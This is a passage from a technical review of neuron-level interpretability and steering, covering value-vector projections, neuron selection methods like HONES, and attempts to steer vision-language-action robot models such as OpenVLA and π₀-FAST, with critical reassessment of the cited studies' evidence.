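*LACUNA* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about this kind of approach. Earlier studies found that editing or unlearning does not succeed because it targets the parameters that localization methods select. And if researchers use one method to decide where knowledge is stored, then score other methods by whether they find the same place, they measure only agreement. *LACUNA* avoids the circularity by fixing in advance which weights will store the information, before the model sees it in training. The noise test partly answers the objection for Hong and colleagues' vectors, since it shows that these vectors matter for the answers. It doesn't show that an unlearning method has failed if it leaves them unchanged and removes the knowledge some other way. (Sparse autoencoders can also erase concepts, as a later comparison explains.)

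### Choosing neurons by their measured effect

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, combine the projection with a measurement of how much each neuron matters for a particular task. They studied two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a method they call HONES:

1. Replace the output of one attention head with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and record how much the model's performance falls. Repeat this for every head and keep the 25 or 30 that matter most.
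2. Compute each neuron's effective score for the correct answer (its activation times the token score).
3. Disrupt the important heads, compute the effective scores again, and rank the neurons by how much their scores fall.

The top-ranked neurons make the right answer more likely and depend on information from the important heads. To test the ranking, the researchers suppressed the top 1 percent of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA, and measured the relative fall in accuracy on questions about images.

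| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Direct logit attribution | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| A gradient-based method (QRNCA) | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

Direct logit attribution measures how much each neuron directly adds to the logit of the correct answer, so it is close to using the effective score alone. It did much better than chance, but HONES caused more than three times as much damage. Without the information about heads, HONES reached only 10.2 and 11.0 percent. The projection is therefore a reasonable first filter, but most of the improvement came from measuring what happens inside the model during the task.

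Suppressing the HONES neurons reduced performance by an average of 18.4 percent in LLaVA and 21.9 percent in Qwen across four tasks (answering questions, reading text in images, writing captions and matching images with text). Improving performance was harder. The researchers took the most important group of neurons for each task and learned a separate scaling factor for each neuron from 2,000 examples, with a penalty for predictions far from the original model's. The average score rose from 0.572 to 0.595 in LLaVA and from 0.626 to 0.640 in Qwen. Learning factors for random neurons didn't help, and doubling the HONES neurons' activations raised the average by only 0.005 in LLaVA and 0.003 in Qwen.

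If removing a neuron makes a model worse, the model needs that neuron, but this kind of ablation result doesn't show that amplifying the neuron would make the model better.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) tries to change the language a model writes in, and compares several ways of choosing which neurons to amplify, including some based on activation statistics. The method of amplification made a large difference. With the baseline selection, the score for shifting the SeaLLM model from Portuguese to Japanese ranged from about 26 to 100 across four methods of amplification. For English, all four scored nearly 100. An attempt at steering may therefore fail because the activation value was wrong, even if the neurons were well chosen.

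### When steering from a token list works

The clearest successes used neurons from the middle and later layers. This makes sense because token lists are more accurate there and fewer layers remain to undo the change. But the pattern is partly due to which layers researchers tested, since Hong and colleagues discarded early layers before running their causal test.

A vector with a clearer token list doesn't always steer better. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors to be added to the residual stream at different depths, then projected them onto the vocabulary. Near the output, the lists were more focused and included words for contrast, qualification and reconsideration. Yet those vectors steered less well than vectors from lower and middle layers, whose lists were diffuse. These were trained steering vectors, not the model's own value vectors, so the result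 may not carry over exactly. But it suggests that token lists are most useful for choosing neurons in late layers, even though interventions there don't necessarily have the most effect.

Steering is also easier when the concept has its own words. Swear words, polite words and the names in Harry Potter all appear in token lists, and the same words largely determine whether the output passes the test. A behavior like giving confident but wrong answers has no distinctive vocabulary, so a search of token lists would probably find nothing useful for it, even if some neurons affect it strongly.

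The number of neurons matters because their direct effects on the logits add up, so their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose each of ten clamped neurons raises the logit of a polite word by 0.3 relative to a swear word. One neuron multiplies the odds of the polite word over the swear word by about 1.35 (e^0.3), but all ten multiply them by about 20 (e³). This may be why ten neurons were enough to change GPT-2's tone, while amplifying a single neuron in Llama usually produced text that was hard to match to the neuron's label.

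Changing a small group of value vectors can alter a behavior, but the model may use many more neurons to produce it. A few value vectors could shift GPT-2's toxicity, and one could hold a good part of Llama's information about a book series. DPO, however, made tiny changes to almost every neuron, and Yang and colleagues needed more than half of the neurons to match its effect. Ten neurons and their token lists are a reasonable starting point for changing the tone of a model's text, but removing a behavior reliably would require testing much more of the network.

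## What do the projections show in models that control robots?

Most vision-language-action (VLA) models start out as language models that also accept images. They have ordinary feed-forward layers, so researchers can project their value vectors onto the vocabulary in the usual way. The results are harder to interpret than in a language model because the output is a movement, which may correspond to one token, a sequence of tokens or no token. Häon and colleagues found that value vectors still have readable word lists after robot training. They concluded that VLA models mix concepts and actions at every layer, but the word lists alone are not enough to show this.

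### How a language model becomes a robot controller

OpenVLA, an open model built on Llama 2, is a typical example. Its developers started from Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model (VLM) that takes images and text and outputs text (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Its vision encoder turns an image into a series of vectors, one for each patch of the image. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors that Llama 2 can take as input, and Llama 2 processes them like extra tokens alongside the written instruction.

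The developers trained this model on 970,000 robot demonstrations to predict the robot's next action from a camera image and an instruction. They made 27 passes through the data, compared with one or two for a typical language model.

VLA models differ mainly in how they produce movements. According to *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), some predict discrete action tokens one at a time, some calculate a whole movement directly, and some generate it from random noise. OpenVLA and π₀-FAST predict different kinds of action tokens, while π₀.₅ generates movements from noise.

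### OpenVLA: one token per bin

OpenVLA describes each step of a movement with seven numbers. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) lists them as three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it is open. The developers divided each number's range into 256 equal bins. They set the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data so that a few extreme movements wouldn't stretch it. Llama 2's tokenizer had only 100 free slots for new tokens, so they overwrote its 256 least used tokens with bin numbers.

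Projecting a value vector onto OpenVLA's "action space" therefore means looking at its scores for those 256 tokens. But the model uses the same 256 tokens for all seven numbers, so a token's meaning depends on which number is being predicted. For example, the action token in one of Häon and colleagues' "up" vectors has the value 0.428 on a scale from −1 to 1. If vertical movements ranged from −2 to 2 cm per step, the token would mean 0.86 cm upwards in the vertical position. If rotations ranged from −0.1 to 0.1 radians, it would mean a turn of about 2.5 degrees in a rotation position. The token fits the word "up" in only one of the seven positions. Finding out what the neuron contributes would require running the model and recording the positions at which the neuron is active.

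Bins also have an order, which words don't, so a list of the top tokens can give the wrong impression. A neuron that promotes 0.4 and −0.4 equally has two action tokens at the top of its list but may leave the average movement unchanged. A better summary is the change in the average. For a small activation m, and ignoring the final normalization and later layers, this is approximately

m × Σ_b p_b (s_b − s̄)(a_b − ā)

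where p_b is the current probability of bin b, s_b is the value vector's score for that bin, a_b is the movement it stands for, and s̄ and ā are the averages weighted by the current probabilities. Suppose the bins −0.4, 0 and 0.4 are equally likely. A neuron with scores of 0, 0 and 1 and an activation of 0.5 moves the average up by about 0.07. A neuron with scores of 1, 0 and 1 doesn't move it at all.

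### π₀-FAST: tokens for compressed movements

Separate bins use many tokens. A chunk of ten time steps with seven numbers each takes 70, although a robot's movement usually changes little from one step to the next. The FAST tokenizer takes advantage of this by compressing the whole chunk. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, describe how it does so in π₀-FAST:

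1. Rescale the numbers, then apply a discrete cosine transform to each dimension of the movement (such as one joint). This replaces the values over time with coefficients for slow and fast variation. For a chunk of H steps with values A_t, coefficient k is Σ_t A_t cos(π(t + ½)k/H).
2. Round the coefficients to whole numbers.
3. Put them in a single sequence, starting with the slowest variation in every dimension.
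4. Replace common runs of numbers with single tokens, using the same kind of merging that builds word pieces in language models.

Suppose one joint has the speeds 1, 2, 3 and 4 over four steps. The transform gives the coefficients 10, −3.15, 0 and −0.22, which round to 10, −3, 0 and 0. Reversing the transform gives speeds of about 1.1, 1.9, 3.1 and 3.9, so two nonzero numbers preserve most of the movement. In π₀-FAST, Chan and Kao observed sequences of 8 to 36 tokens representing ten steps of eight numbers each.

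A value vector's score for a FAST token is much harder to interpret than its score for an OpenVLA bin. A FAST token may cover several joints at once. The same token describes the overall movement when it occurs near the start of the sequence and fine corrections when it occurs near the end. Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) also point out in *TOAST* that different token sequences can decode to exactly the same movement. A projection therefore identifies which tokens a neuron promotes, but those tokens don't correspond to a fixed direction or speed.

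Chan and Kao's experiments show that one token may have little effect on what a robot does. They placed four blocks around a bowl, gave π₀-FAST an instruction that didn't specify which block to pick up, and inserted tokens for a movement towards one of the blocks. The arm picked up and placed the intended block in 38 percent of trials with one inserted token, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and in every trial with two. A neuron has even less influence than an inserted token, because it only makes some tokens more likely.

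### π₀.₅: no action vocabulary

π₀.₅ generates its movements without action tokens. As Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe it, a vision encoder and a Gemma language model process the images and the instruction. A smaller transformer called the action expert, with 300 million parameters, takes information from them through attention and produces the movement.

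The action expert learns by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated movement x₁ with random noise x₀ to get x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, where t is between 0 and 1, and the expert learns to predict x₁ − x₀ from the mixture. If the noise is −1 and the demonstrated movement is 3, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 1 and the correct prediction is 4. To generate a movement, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly adds a small fraction of the expert's current prediction. With ten equal steps and perfect predictions, each step in this example adds 0.4, which takes the value from −1 to 3.

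The expert has its own value vectors. According to *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), it has 18 layers of 4,096 neurons, which makes 73,728 value vectors with 1,024 entries each. The rows of Gemma's unembedding matrix have 2,048 entries, so you can't take their dot product with the expert's value vectors.

The natural substitute is the expert's output matrix W, which turns its final state into one number per dimension of the movement. For a value vector v, the product Wv would show directly how the neuron pushes the arm. Suppose v is (1, 0.5, −1), the row of W for vertical movement is (0.2, 0, −0.1) and the row for sideways movement is (0, 0.2, 0.1). The product is 0.3 for vertical movement and 0 for sideways movement, so the neuron pushes the arm only vertically.

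In π₀.₅, the calculation would need two corrections. First, the normalization before W depends on the denoising step, so the same value vector can have a different effect at each of the ten steps. Second, the sign needs checking. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) notes that an implementation may train the expert to predict the difference in the opposite direction, x₀ − x₁, in which case a positive number would mean down instead of up.

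No published study seems to have applied this projection to single value vectors. The closest is *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied an "action lens" to complete states. The lens passes the state after each layer and denoising step through the model's own normalization and output matrix, much as the logit lens does with words. The study used it to compare movements under different instructions, with the images and random noise held fixed. In π₀.₅ and three other models, a random sentence generally changed the decoded movement most, naming another object in the scene changed it less, and naming an absent object changed it least. The comparison used one successful rollout per model and measured only the size of the change, not whether the arm would move towards the named object.

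*rMuscle* (2026) examines single neurons in π₀.₅'s action expert, but it measures only the size of each one's output (activation size times vector length). Half the neurons account for 84.4 percent of the total. The neurons that matter most differ between tasks.

Gemma's value vectors can still be projected onto words in a model like π₀.₅, but the resulting word lists may show nothing about robot training. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), training changes only the part that generates movement, so the word lists for the rest of the model don't change. Other developers train the language model on robot data. *ActionCodec* (2026) notes that some recent models with continuous output also learn to predict discrete action tokens as an extra task. Action tokens could then appear in the word lists even though a different part of the model generates the robot's movements.

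### What Häon and colleagues found

Häon and colleagues compared PaliGemma-3B, a VLM, with the robot model built from it. They call the robot model π₀, but its token lists contain action tokens, so it must be π₀-FAST. They picked ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers in both models and applied Geva and colleagues' rule, which requires four matching tokens in the top 30. They counted a pattern as non-semantic if it had a shallow explanation, such as the words beginning with the same three letters. The table shows some of the top ten tokens for five of their examples.

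| Model and layer | Tokens | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, layer 14 | mouse, keyboard, keys, KEY, clavier | Mice and keyboards |
| π₀-FAST, layer 1 | Action tokens 701, 689, 706 and 695 | Action tokens (non-semantic) |
| π₀-FAST, layer 14 | maneu, shenan, affor, impra, increa | None |
| π₀-FAST, layer 15 | tough, strength, toughness, strongest | Strong |
| π₀-FAST, layer 18 | javier, jorge, alberto, felipe, ricardo | Given names |

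Readable patterns were about as common in the robot model as in the VLM, and many were semantic in both. This is informative because a model that outputs only action tokens could have lost these patterns in training. But with 180 vectors per model, the comparison could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. Häon and colleagues also report no comparison with random vectors, which had produced many apparent patterns in GPT-2. Their labels are debatable too, since they found no pattern in "maneu, shenan, affor", although all three are beginnings of English words.

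They then counted how many of each value vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens, in both π₀-FAST and OpenVLA. The share was highest in the last layer and at least a few percent in every other layer. They also state that robot training rewired fewer than 25 percent of the neurons, but the measurement they describe is a share of tokens, not of neurons. A share of 20 percent could mean that every neuron has 20 action tokens in its top 100, or that a fifth of the neurons have only action tokens and the rest have none.

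Action tokens make up about 0.8 percent of the vocabulary in both models (256 of 32,000 in OpenVLA, and 2,048 of about 257,000 in π₀-FAST if it uses the public FAST tokenizer). A few percent is therefore several times what one would expect if all tokens were equally likely to appear. Robot training may not explain all of that excess, because OpenVLA's action tokens took over the slots of rare tokens, and some value vectors in language models promote rare tokens in general. Such a vector could have action tokens in its list even if robot training hadn't changed it. Counting the same slots in the original VLM would show how much of the share came from robot training, but Häon and colleagues don't report that count.

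Their last comparison avoids this problem because both models had already learned action tokens. They compared π₀-FAST with a version trained further on DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations. For each token, they counted how many value vectors had it in their top 100 before and after the further training, and used a two-proportion z-test to measure how surprising the difference was. If a rare token goes from b top-100 lists to a, its z-score is roughly (a − b)/√(a + b). An increase from 100 lists to 120 gives 1.35, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for a single test.

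Nearly all the largest changes involved action tokens. Different action tokens appeared about equally often before the extra training, but afterwards some were much more common than others, presumably because the DROID robot uses some movements more often.

The counts for words changed much less. The 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions appeared in 1.2 times as many lists after training, with an average z-score of 1.0. Häon and colleagues suggest that words in the instructions help preserve those words in the value vectors. That is plausible, but every list contains exactly 100 tokens, so if some action tokens drop out, other tokens must replace them. Without the same ratio for words that aren't in the instructions, it isn't clear that the instructions caused the increase.

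### Do the models combine concepts and actions at every depth?

Häon and colleagues infer from these results that VLA models reason about movements by mixing concepts with action tokens at all layers, refining the movement from the start. They acknowledge that the lists don't prove a causal link between particular concepts and the robot's behavior. A simpler explanation is that the words may be left over from the VLM's training, with nothing in robot training to remove them.

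The mathematics of training makes this likely. For a value vector vᵢ in the last block, ignoring normalization, the gradient of the loss at one position is

mᵢ Σ_w (p_w − y_w) e_w

where mᵢ is the neuron's activation, p_w is the predicted probability of token w, e_w is that token's row in the unembedding matrix, and y_w is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. OpenVLA's developers trained on action tokens only and continued until the model predicted over 95 percent of them correctly. By then, ordinary words must have had almost no probability, so their terms in the sum were close to zero. Training was adjusting the value vector along the rows for action tokens and had almost no reason to erase "keyboard".

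In every layer, a value vector's gradient is scaled by its neuron's activation, mᵢ. If a neuron is never active on robot data, the gradient is zero and the value vector does not change, apart from any weight decay. The neurons that the robot model uses least may therefore have the best-preserved word lists. The vector for "javier, jorge, alberto" in the last layer of π₀-FAST is probably one example, since controlling a robot arm rarely involves Spanish first names. Preference training had a similar result in GPT-2, where the toxic value vectors hardly changed although the model's behavior did.

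The action tokens in early layers may instead reflect the current input, not a prediction about the next movement. π₀-FAST takes each token it generates as input when predicting the next, and PaliGemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens. A first-layer neuron may therefore list action tokens because it responds to them as input. Recording whether the neuron is active before the first action token would help distinguish the two explanations. The input explanation works less well for OpenVLA, because Llama 2 has separate input and output matrices.

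Words about movement are also spread unevenly over the layers. Häon and colleagues list the index numbers of the 24 value vectors they picked from π₀-FAST by keywords such as "low" and "fast". If the numbering runs layer by layer, as it does for OpenVLA, 21 of them are in layers 15 to 17 and the other three are in layers 1, 5 and 7. Of the ten "up" vectors in OpenVLA, nine are in layers 21 to 30 of 32 and one is in layer 14. These lists give little support for clear movement concepts at all depths, although the early layers may represent the same concepts in different coordinates.

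Some vectors combine words with actions. The top ten tokens for one vector in layer 15 of π₀-FAST include "slow", "slowly" and four action tokens. Their appearance in the same list is better evidence of a link between the words and the actions than two separate lists would be, but Häon and colleagues don't report whether the action tokens stand for slow movements.

Other studies have found that different layers play different roles. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the gripper's position could be read from the first layer onwards, while the target object's position emerged only between layers 12 and 21 of the VLM. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) tested which layers pass the choice of target to the action expert. In MolmoBot, replacing only the information passed at layer 24 produced over half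 of the change in the arm's path that a different target would cause. These results weaken the case for steady refinement from the first layer to the last. However, these models have separate action experts, so OpenVLA and π₀-FAST may work differently.

A model may represent a concept without acting on it. Jiang and colleagues could identify the object named in the instruction almost perfectly from the models' internal states, even though the models usually reached for a different object. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) also found that most of the VLA models they studied relied more on the camera images than on the instruction whenever the scene made the goal clear.

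*Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) is the most direct test of whether word directions control movement. It studies G0.5, a two-armed robot model that writes a short plan, then a token that selects an arm, then the action tokens. The same network produces all of these from one vocabulary, so if words and actions share directions in any model, they should in this one. The paper uses the Jacobian lens to find the directions for "left" and "right" in the residual stream, then swaps their strengths in blocks 9 to 21 of 24.

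The swap reversed the side in 45 of the 51 plans that named one, but it never made the other arm reach instead in the 35 cases where an arm had been reaching. Swapping the words in the instruction itself redirected 10 of the 35. Directions from the ordinary logit lens, which token lists use, gave similar results to those from the Jacobian lens. The word directions had some effect on movement, since the swap stopped the arm in 11 cases, compared with at most 5 for random edits of the same size, but they didn't determine which arm moved.

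The researchers then looked at how the residual stream changes when the instruction names the other hand. Only 1 to 5 percent of the change, measured by squared length, lay along the directions for "left" and "right". Pushing the stream along that part of the change affected which arms moved in 1 of 36 cases, while pushing it equally hard along the rest did so in 35. A projection onto those two words would therefore have shown almost none of the signal that could switch arms.

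Unlike the models that Häon and colleagues studied, G0.5 uses a recurrent memory instead of ordinary attention in 18 of its 24 blocks, and its action tokens depended mainly on that memory. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk also edited directions in the residual stream, not neurons, and decoded the movements without running them on a robot. Their result shows that a shared vocabulary for words and actions doesn't guarantee shared control of them, but words may still guide movement in OpenVLA or π₀-FAST. The steering experiments are more relevant to those two models. In them, Häon and colleagues activated value vectors chosen for the words they project onto and measured how the arm moved.

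## Does activating chosen value vectors change how a robot moves?

Activating a few chosen value vectors can change how a robot arm moves. Activating neurons with "low" or "slow" in their token lists has kept an arm lower or shortened the movements a model predicts, but there is much less evidence that activating "high" or "fast" neurons does the opposite. Strong activation can also make the robot fail at its task.

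### "Fast" and "slow" neurons in simulation

Häon and colleagues first tested OpenVLA in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used a version with extra training on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-step tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

The researchers picked "fast" and "slow" sets of value vectors by hand from the token lists. During each rollout (one complete attempt at a task), they clamped every neuron in a set to the same activation. They tried sets of 10 and 20 neurons and activations of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20, and ran ten rollouts per task for each combination. They fixed the random seeds so they could compare matching runs.

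The gripper moved 27.73 percent further on average with the "fast" sets than with the "slow" ones, and the largest difference was 148.54 percent. The researchers report that all ten matched comparisons were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The "fast" neurons were compared only with "slow" neurons, so these numbers don't show that the "fast" neurons made the robot faster. Suppose the unsteered arm would have moved 100 mm. The average gap could mean that the "fast" set raised this to 128 mm and the "slow" set changed nothing, or that the "fast" set changed nothing and the "slow" set cut it to 78 mm. Both sets could also have slowed the arm, to about 90 mm with the "fast" set and 70 mm with the "slow" set.

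Häon and colleagues also found that the effects varied a lot in size, with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) ranging from −0.091 to 1.419. The highest value is a large effect, but the negative value presumably means that the "slow" set moved the arm slightly further in at least one comparison.

It is hard to see how such a small effect could be statistically significant. If each pair consisted of two rollouts, there were 100 pairs per comparison, and a d of 0.091 would typically give a p-value of about 0.36. A p-value below 0.001 would require about 1,300 pairs, unless the two rollouts in each pair were extremely similar. The researchers may have paired individual time steps instead, which would make the results look more certain than they are because steps from the same rollout aren't independent. Two set sizes and six activations should also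 have produced 12 comparisons, not ten.

Häon and colleagues report no task success rates for their simulations. This matters because a robot can also move a long way by swinging its arm aimlessly.

### "Up" neurons at different depths

In the second simulation, Häon and colleagues tested whether it matters which layers the neurons come from. They used the automatic grouping procedure to find "up" neurons in the first half of OpenVLA's layers, in the second half, and in the whole model. They tried three group sizes and a similar range of activations. The gripper's average displacement along the Y axis was 0.098 with neurons from the whole model, 0.086 with late neurons and 0.007 with early ones.

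The choice of axis is puzzling because Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, who also tested robot models in LIBERO, treated z as the vertical axis in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). If Y was horizontal in the "up" experiment too, the result shows that late "up" neurons moved the arm but not that they raised it.

Nine of the ten "up" neurons listed for the whole model are in its second half, which probably explains why the whole-model and late groups did about equally well. The result for early neurons may have been weak because later layers undid their effect, or because the early group was a poor match for "up", as token lists are less reliable in early layers. Searching the early layers with a tuned lens would help distinguish between these explanations.

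The researchers also tried a variant of clamping that fixed only the first of the two factors in a gated neuron's activation and let the second vary with the input. In exploratory tests, this worked about as well as ordinary clamping. That is surprising if the token lists explain clamping's effect, because the second factor can be negative, which reverses the neuron's effect.

### "Low" and "slow" neurons on a physical arm

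The strongest evidence from Häon and colleagues comes from a UR5, an industrial robot arm, controlled by π₀-FAST. The model had never been trained on this setup and couldn't do the tasks, so the researchers collected demonstrations with a joystick and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of two tasks:

- **Height.** The robot puts a toy penguin in a basket. The 75 demonstrations carried it at a low, medium or high level, 25 times each.
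- **Speed.** The robot puts a toy seal on a blue or white plate. The 120 demonstrations were slow, medium or fast, 40 of each.

The instructions did not include these variations. For example, every penguin demonstration had the instruction "place penguin in basket". The model therefore had no direct way to learn from the fine-tuning data which movements go with "low" or "slow".

For each concept, the researchers chose six value vectors by keyword and clamped their activations to 10. They compared this with no steering, with six random neurons clamped to 10, and with extra words in the instruction ("low place penguin in basket"). They ran ten rollouts per condition.

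Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the shortest distances between successive actions. Activating the "high", "fast" or random neurons made little difference compared with no steering. Changing the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. However, Häon and colleagues go further on their project page than in their paper, presenting all four concepts as working on the arm.

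In the speed test, the researchers ran every version of the model on the same input at each step and recorded the predicted actions. The arm carried out only the unsteered prediction, so the "slow" neurons never controlled it. The comparison is fair because every version faced identical situations, but it can't show whether a steered robot would have completed the task slowly or got stuck halfway. The height test doesn't have this problem, because the steered model controlled the arm.

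The fine-tuning data also made steering easier, because both copies of the model had already learned from demonstrations of the intended behavior. The neurons may only have helped to select one of several familiar movements. The researchers chose this design to test whether the model would connect unlabeled variations with words. It leaves open whether the same neurons could produce a movement outside the training data.

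Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" did little because the model already represented its normal movements as high and fast. That is possible, but the demonstrations were evenly divided among three heights and three speeds, so the robot should have had room to move higher and faster unless the model was biased toward the high and fast demonstrations.

The random control is useful but weak, because it uses the same six random neurons throughout. Nearly all the chosen neurons also appear to be in layers 15 to 17 of 18, where a random set of six would have only one on average. The random set may therefore have done little because of its neurons' layers rather than their token lists. A better control would use, say, 20 random sets from the same layers as the chosen neurons. If the "low" set had no special effect, it would lower the arm more than all 20 only about 5 percent of the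 time (1 in 21).

The instruction control was weak too. Fine-tuning on one or two fixed sentences may have taught the model to ignore the wording, and "slow safe place seal on blue plate" isn't a natural way to ask for a slow movement. The "slow" set mixed two concepts because the researchers searched for both "slow" and "safe". Three of its six vectors have word lists about safety, so it is unclear which vectors shortened the movements. The results for both tasks are box plots without significance tests.

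Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models, between tasks and over time, so an "up" neuron may not always have the same effect. They don't know how fine-tuning affects steering, and they tested only tasks in which a single arm picks things up and puts them down.

### Tests by other researchers

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared their own method with value-vector steering on π₀.₅, which generates movements without action tokens but whose language model still has a vocabulary. In simulation, the robot had to lift an object while carrying it, either by no more than 10 cm or by at least 20 cm. With value-vector steering, it met the first requirement in about 74 percent of rollouts and the second in none. As on the UR5, steering downwards worked much better than steering upwards.

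They also tested how the robot grasped objects and which objects it chose. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted. The wine bottle result comes from 100 simulated rollouts, and each of the others comes from 50 rollouts on a physical robot.

| Desired behavior | No steering | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
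| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Activating value vectors worked better than changing the instructions for controlling which object the robot chose, but worse for controlling how it grasped one. The oven result is impressive, but the blender result could be due to chance. One plausible reason for the difference between objects and grasps is that "glass" and "banana" are common words with their own tokens, while no single word means grasping a bottle by its base.

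The last column shows Buurmeijer and colleagues' own method, which trains a linear model to predict a behavior from π₀.₅'s internal state. If the prediction falls outside the desired range, the method makes the smallest change to the state that brings the prediction back into range. This method performed best in every comparison, but it needs examples of the behavior, and activating value vectors doesn't. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a baseline.

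Students have also reproduced the value-vector method on OpenVLA, and several groups have steered robots with SAE features, as a later comparison explains.

Other steering methods also seem to slow robots down more easily than they speed them up. In *DiMaS* (2026), Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues edited the internal states of π₀.₅ and a smaller model, SmolVLA, and got more statistically reliable results when reducing speed or vertical movement than when increasing them. Some of this may be a side effect of disturbing the model. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's internal states with slightly inaccurate copies, and failed rollouts typically ended with the robot barely moving. A "slow" set could therefore seem to work just by disrupting the model. Random neurons had little effect on the UR5,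 which is evidence against this explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if they had come from the same layers as the chosen ones.

### Adjusting the strength during a task

Häon and colleagues kept each activation fixed for the whole task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right strength changes during the task. For example, raising its arm may help a robot carry a mug, but it needs to lower the arm to put the mug in a microwave. The paper's method, CTRL-STEER, adjusts the strength at every step.

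Babu and colleagues chose neurons in much the same way as before. For each of six words ("up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward"), they took the five neurons in OpenVLA whose top tokens were closest in meaning. They then removed neurons with mixed token lists by hand and kept ten.

The simpler of their two controllers is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool in engineering. It measures the error e, which is the target height or speed minus the current one, and sets the activation to

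α = 4e + 0.5 × (sum of all errors so far) + (change in e since the last step)

The first term responds to the current error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. The researchers limited the activation to between 0 and 20. Suppose the arm starts at a height of 1 m and the target is 2 m, so the first error is 1. If the arm then rises to 1.1 m, the next error is 0.9 and the activation is 3.6 + 0.95 − 0.1 = 4.45.

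The researchers set the target at twice the starting height, which the unsteered arm never reached, so the error stays positive and the sum keeps growing. If the arm in the example stayed at 1.1 m, the activation would reach its limit of 20 after about 36 steps. The researchers mention a 20-step horizon, which may mean that the sum covers only the last 20 steps. In that case, the activation would level off at about 12.6. Either way, the controller would soon apply a nearly constant strength.

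The PID controller also gives all ten neurons the same activation, although their words include opposites such as "up" and "down". Feedback can correct an error only if a higher activation raises the arm, and activating opposing neurons together might not raise it.

The second controller can set each neuron separately. It is a small network trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for height or speed and for completing the task. It starts from the PID controller's choices and is trained separately on each task. Its inputs are the neurons' activations, their latest changes, its own previous settings and the time elapsed. They don't include the arm's height or speed, so it has to infer these from the neurons' activity.

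### What the controllers changed

The table shows Babu and colleagues' results averaged over four sets of ten LIBERO tasks. The researchers were trying to increase both height and speed.

| Steering | Task success, height test | Average height | Task success, speed test | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant activation of 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
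| Constant activation of 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Constant activation of 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Babu and colleagues emphasize success rates. They report 73.88 percent for height and 76.12 percent for speed with the learned controller, and rates as low as 1.8 percent with constant activation. The 71.37 percent that their summary mentions in the same sentence as the PID controller is the unsteered model's success rate.

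The controllers kept task success high but barely changed the average height or speed. A constant activation of 5 had almost the same effect. These results are weak evidence that feedback improves steering, because a controller that does nothing would also preserve task success.

The learned controller's advantage in success rate is also uncertain. Each average covers about 800 rollouts, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance, and the advantage in the height test is only 2.5 points. The advantage is larger in the speed test, but it depends on a success rate of 66.5 percent for LIBERO-Long. The paper's task-by-task results for that set average 58.0 percent, and using that figure would lower the overall success rate from 76.1 to 74.0 percent.

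The learned controller also had the advantage of being trained on each task with a reward for success. For a closer comparison, Babu and colleagues report results for constant activation at the best strength for each task. In the height test, these results average 75.6 percent, slightly above the learned controller's average. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates this number, but tuning a constant strength for each task may still work about as well as the learned controller.

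The researchers argue that averages hide the effect of steering, because the arm spends much of its time low or nearly still while handling objects. They therefore also measured the "area above threshold", which adds up how far the arm is above a certain height over the whole rollout. But a robot that gets stuck in mid-air keeps adding to this score until time runs out. When they clamped neurons to 20 in another model, X-VLA, the area rose from 162 to 627, but the arm's average and 95th-percentile heights fell, and task success dropped from 59 to 25 percent. In OpenVLA on LIBERO, the average area was 96 both with and without the learned controller.

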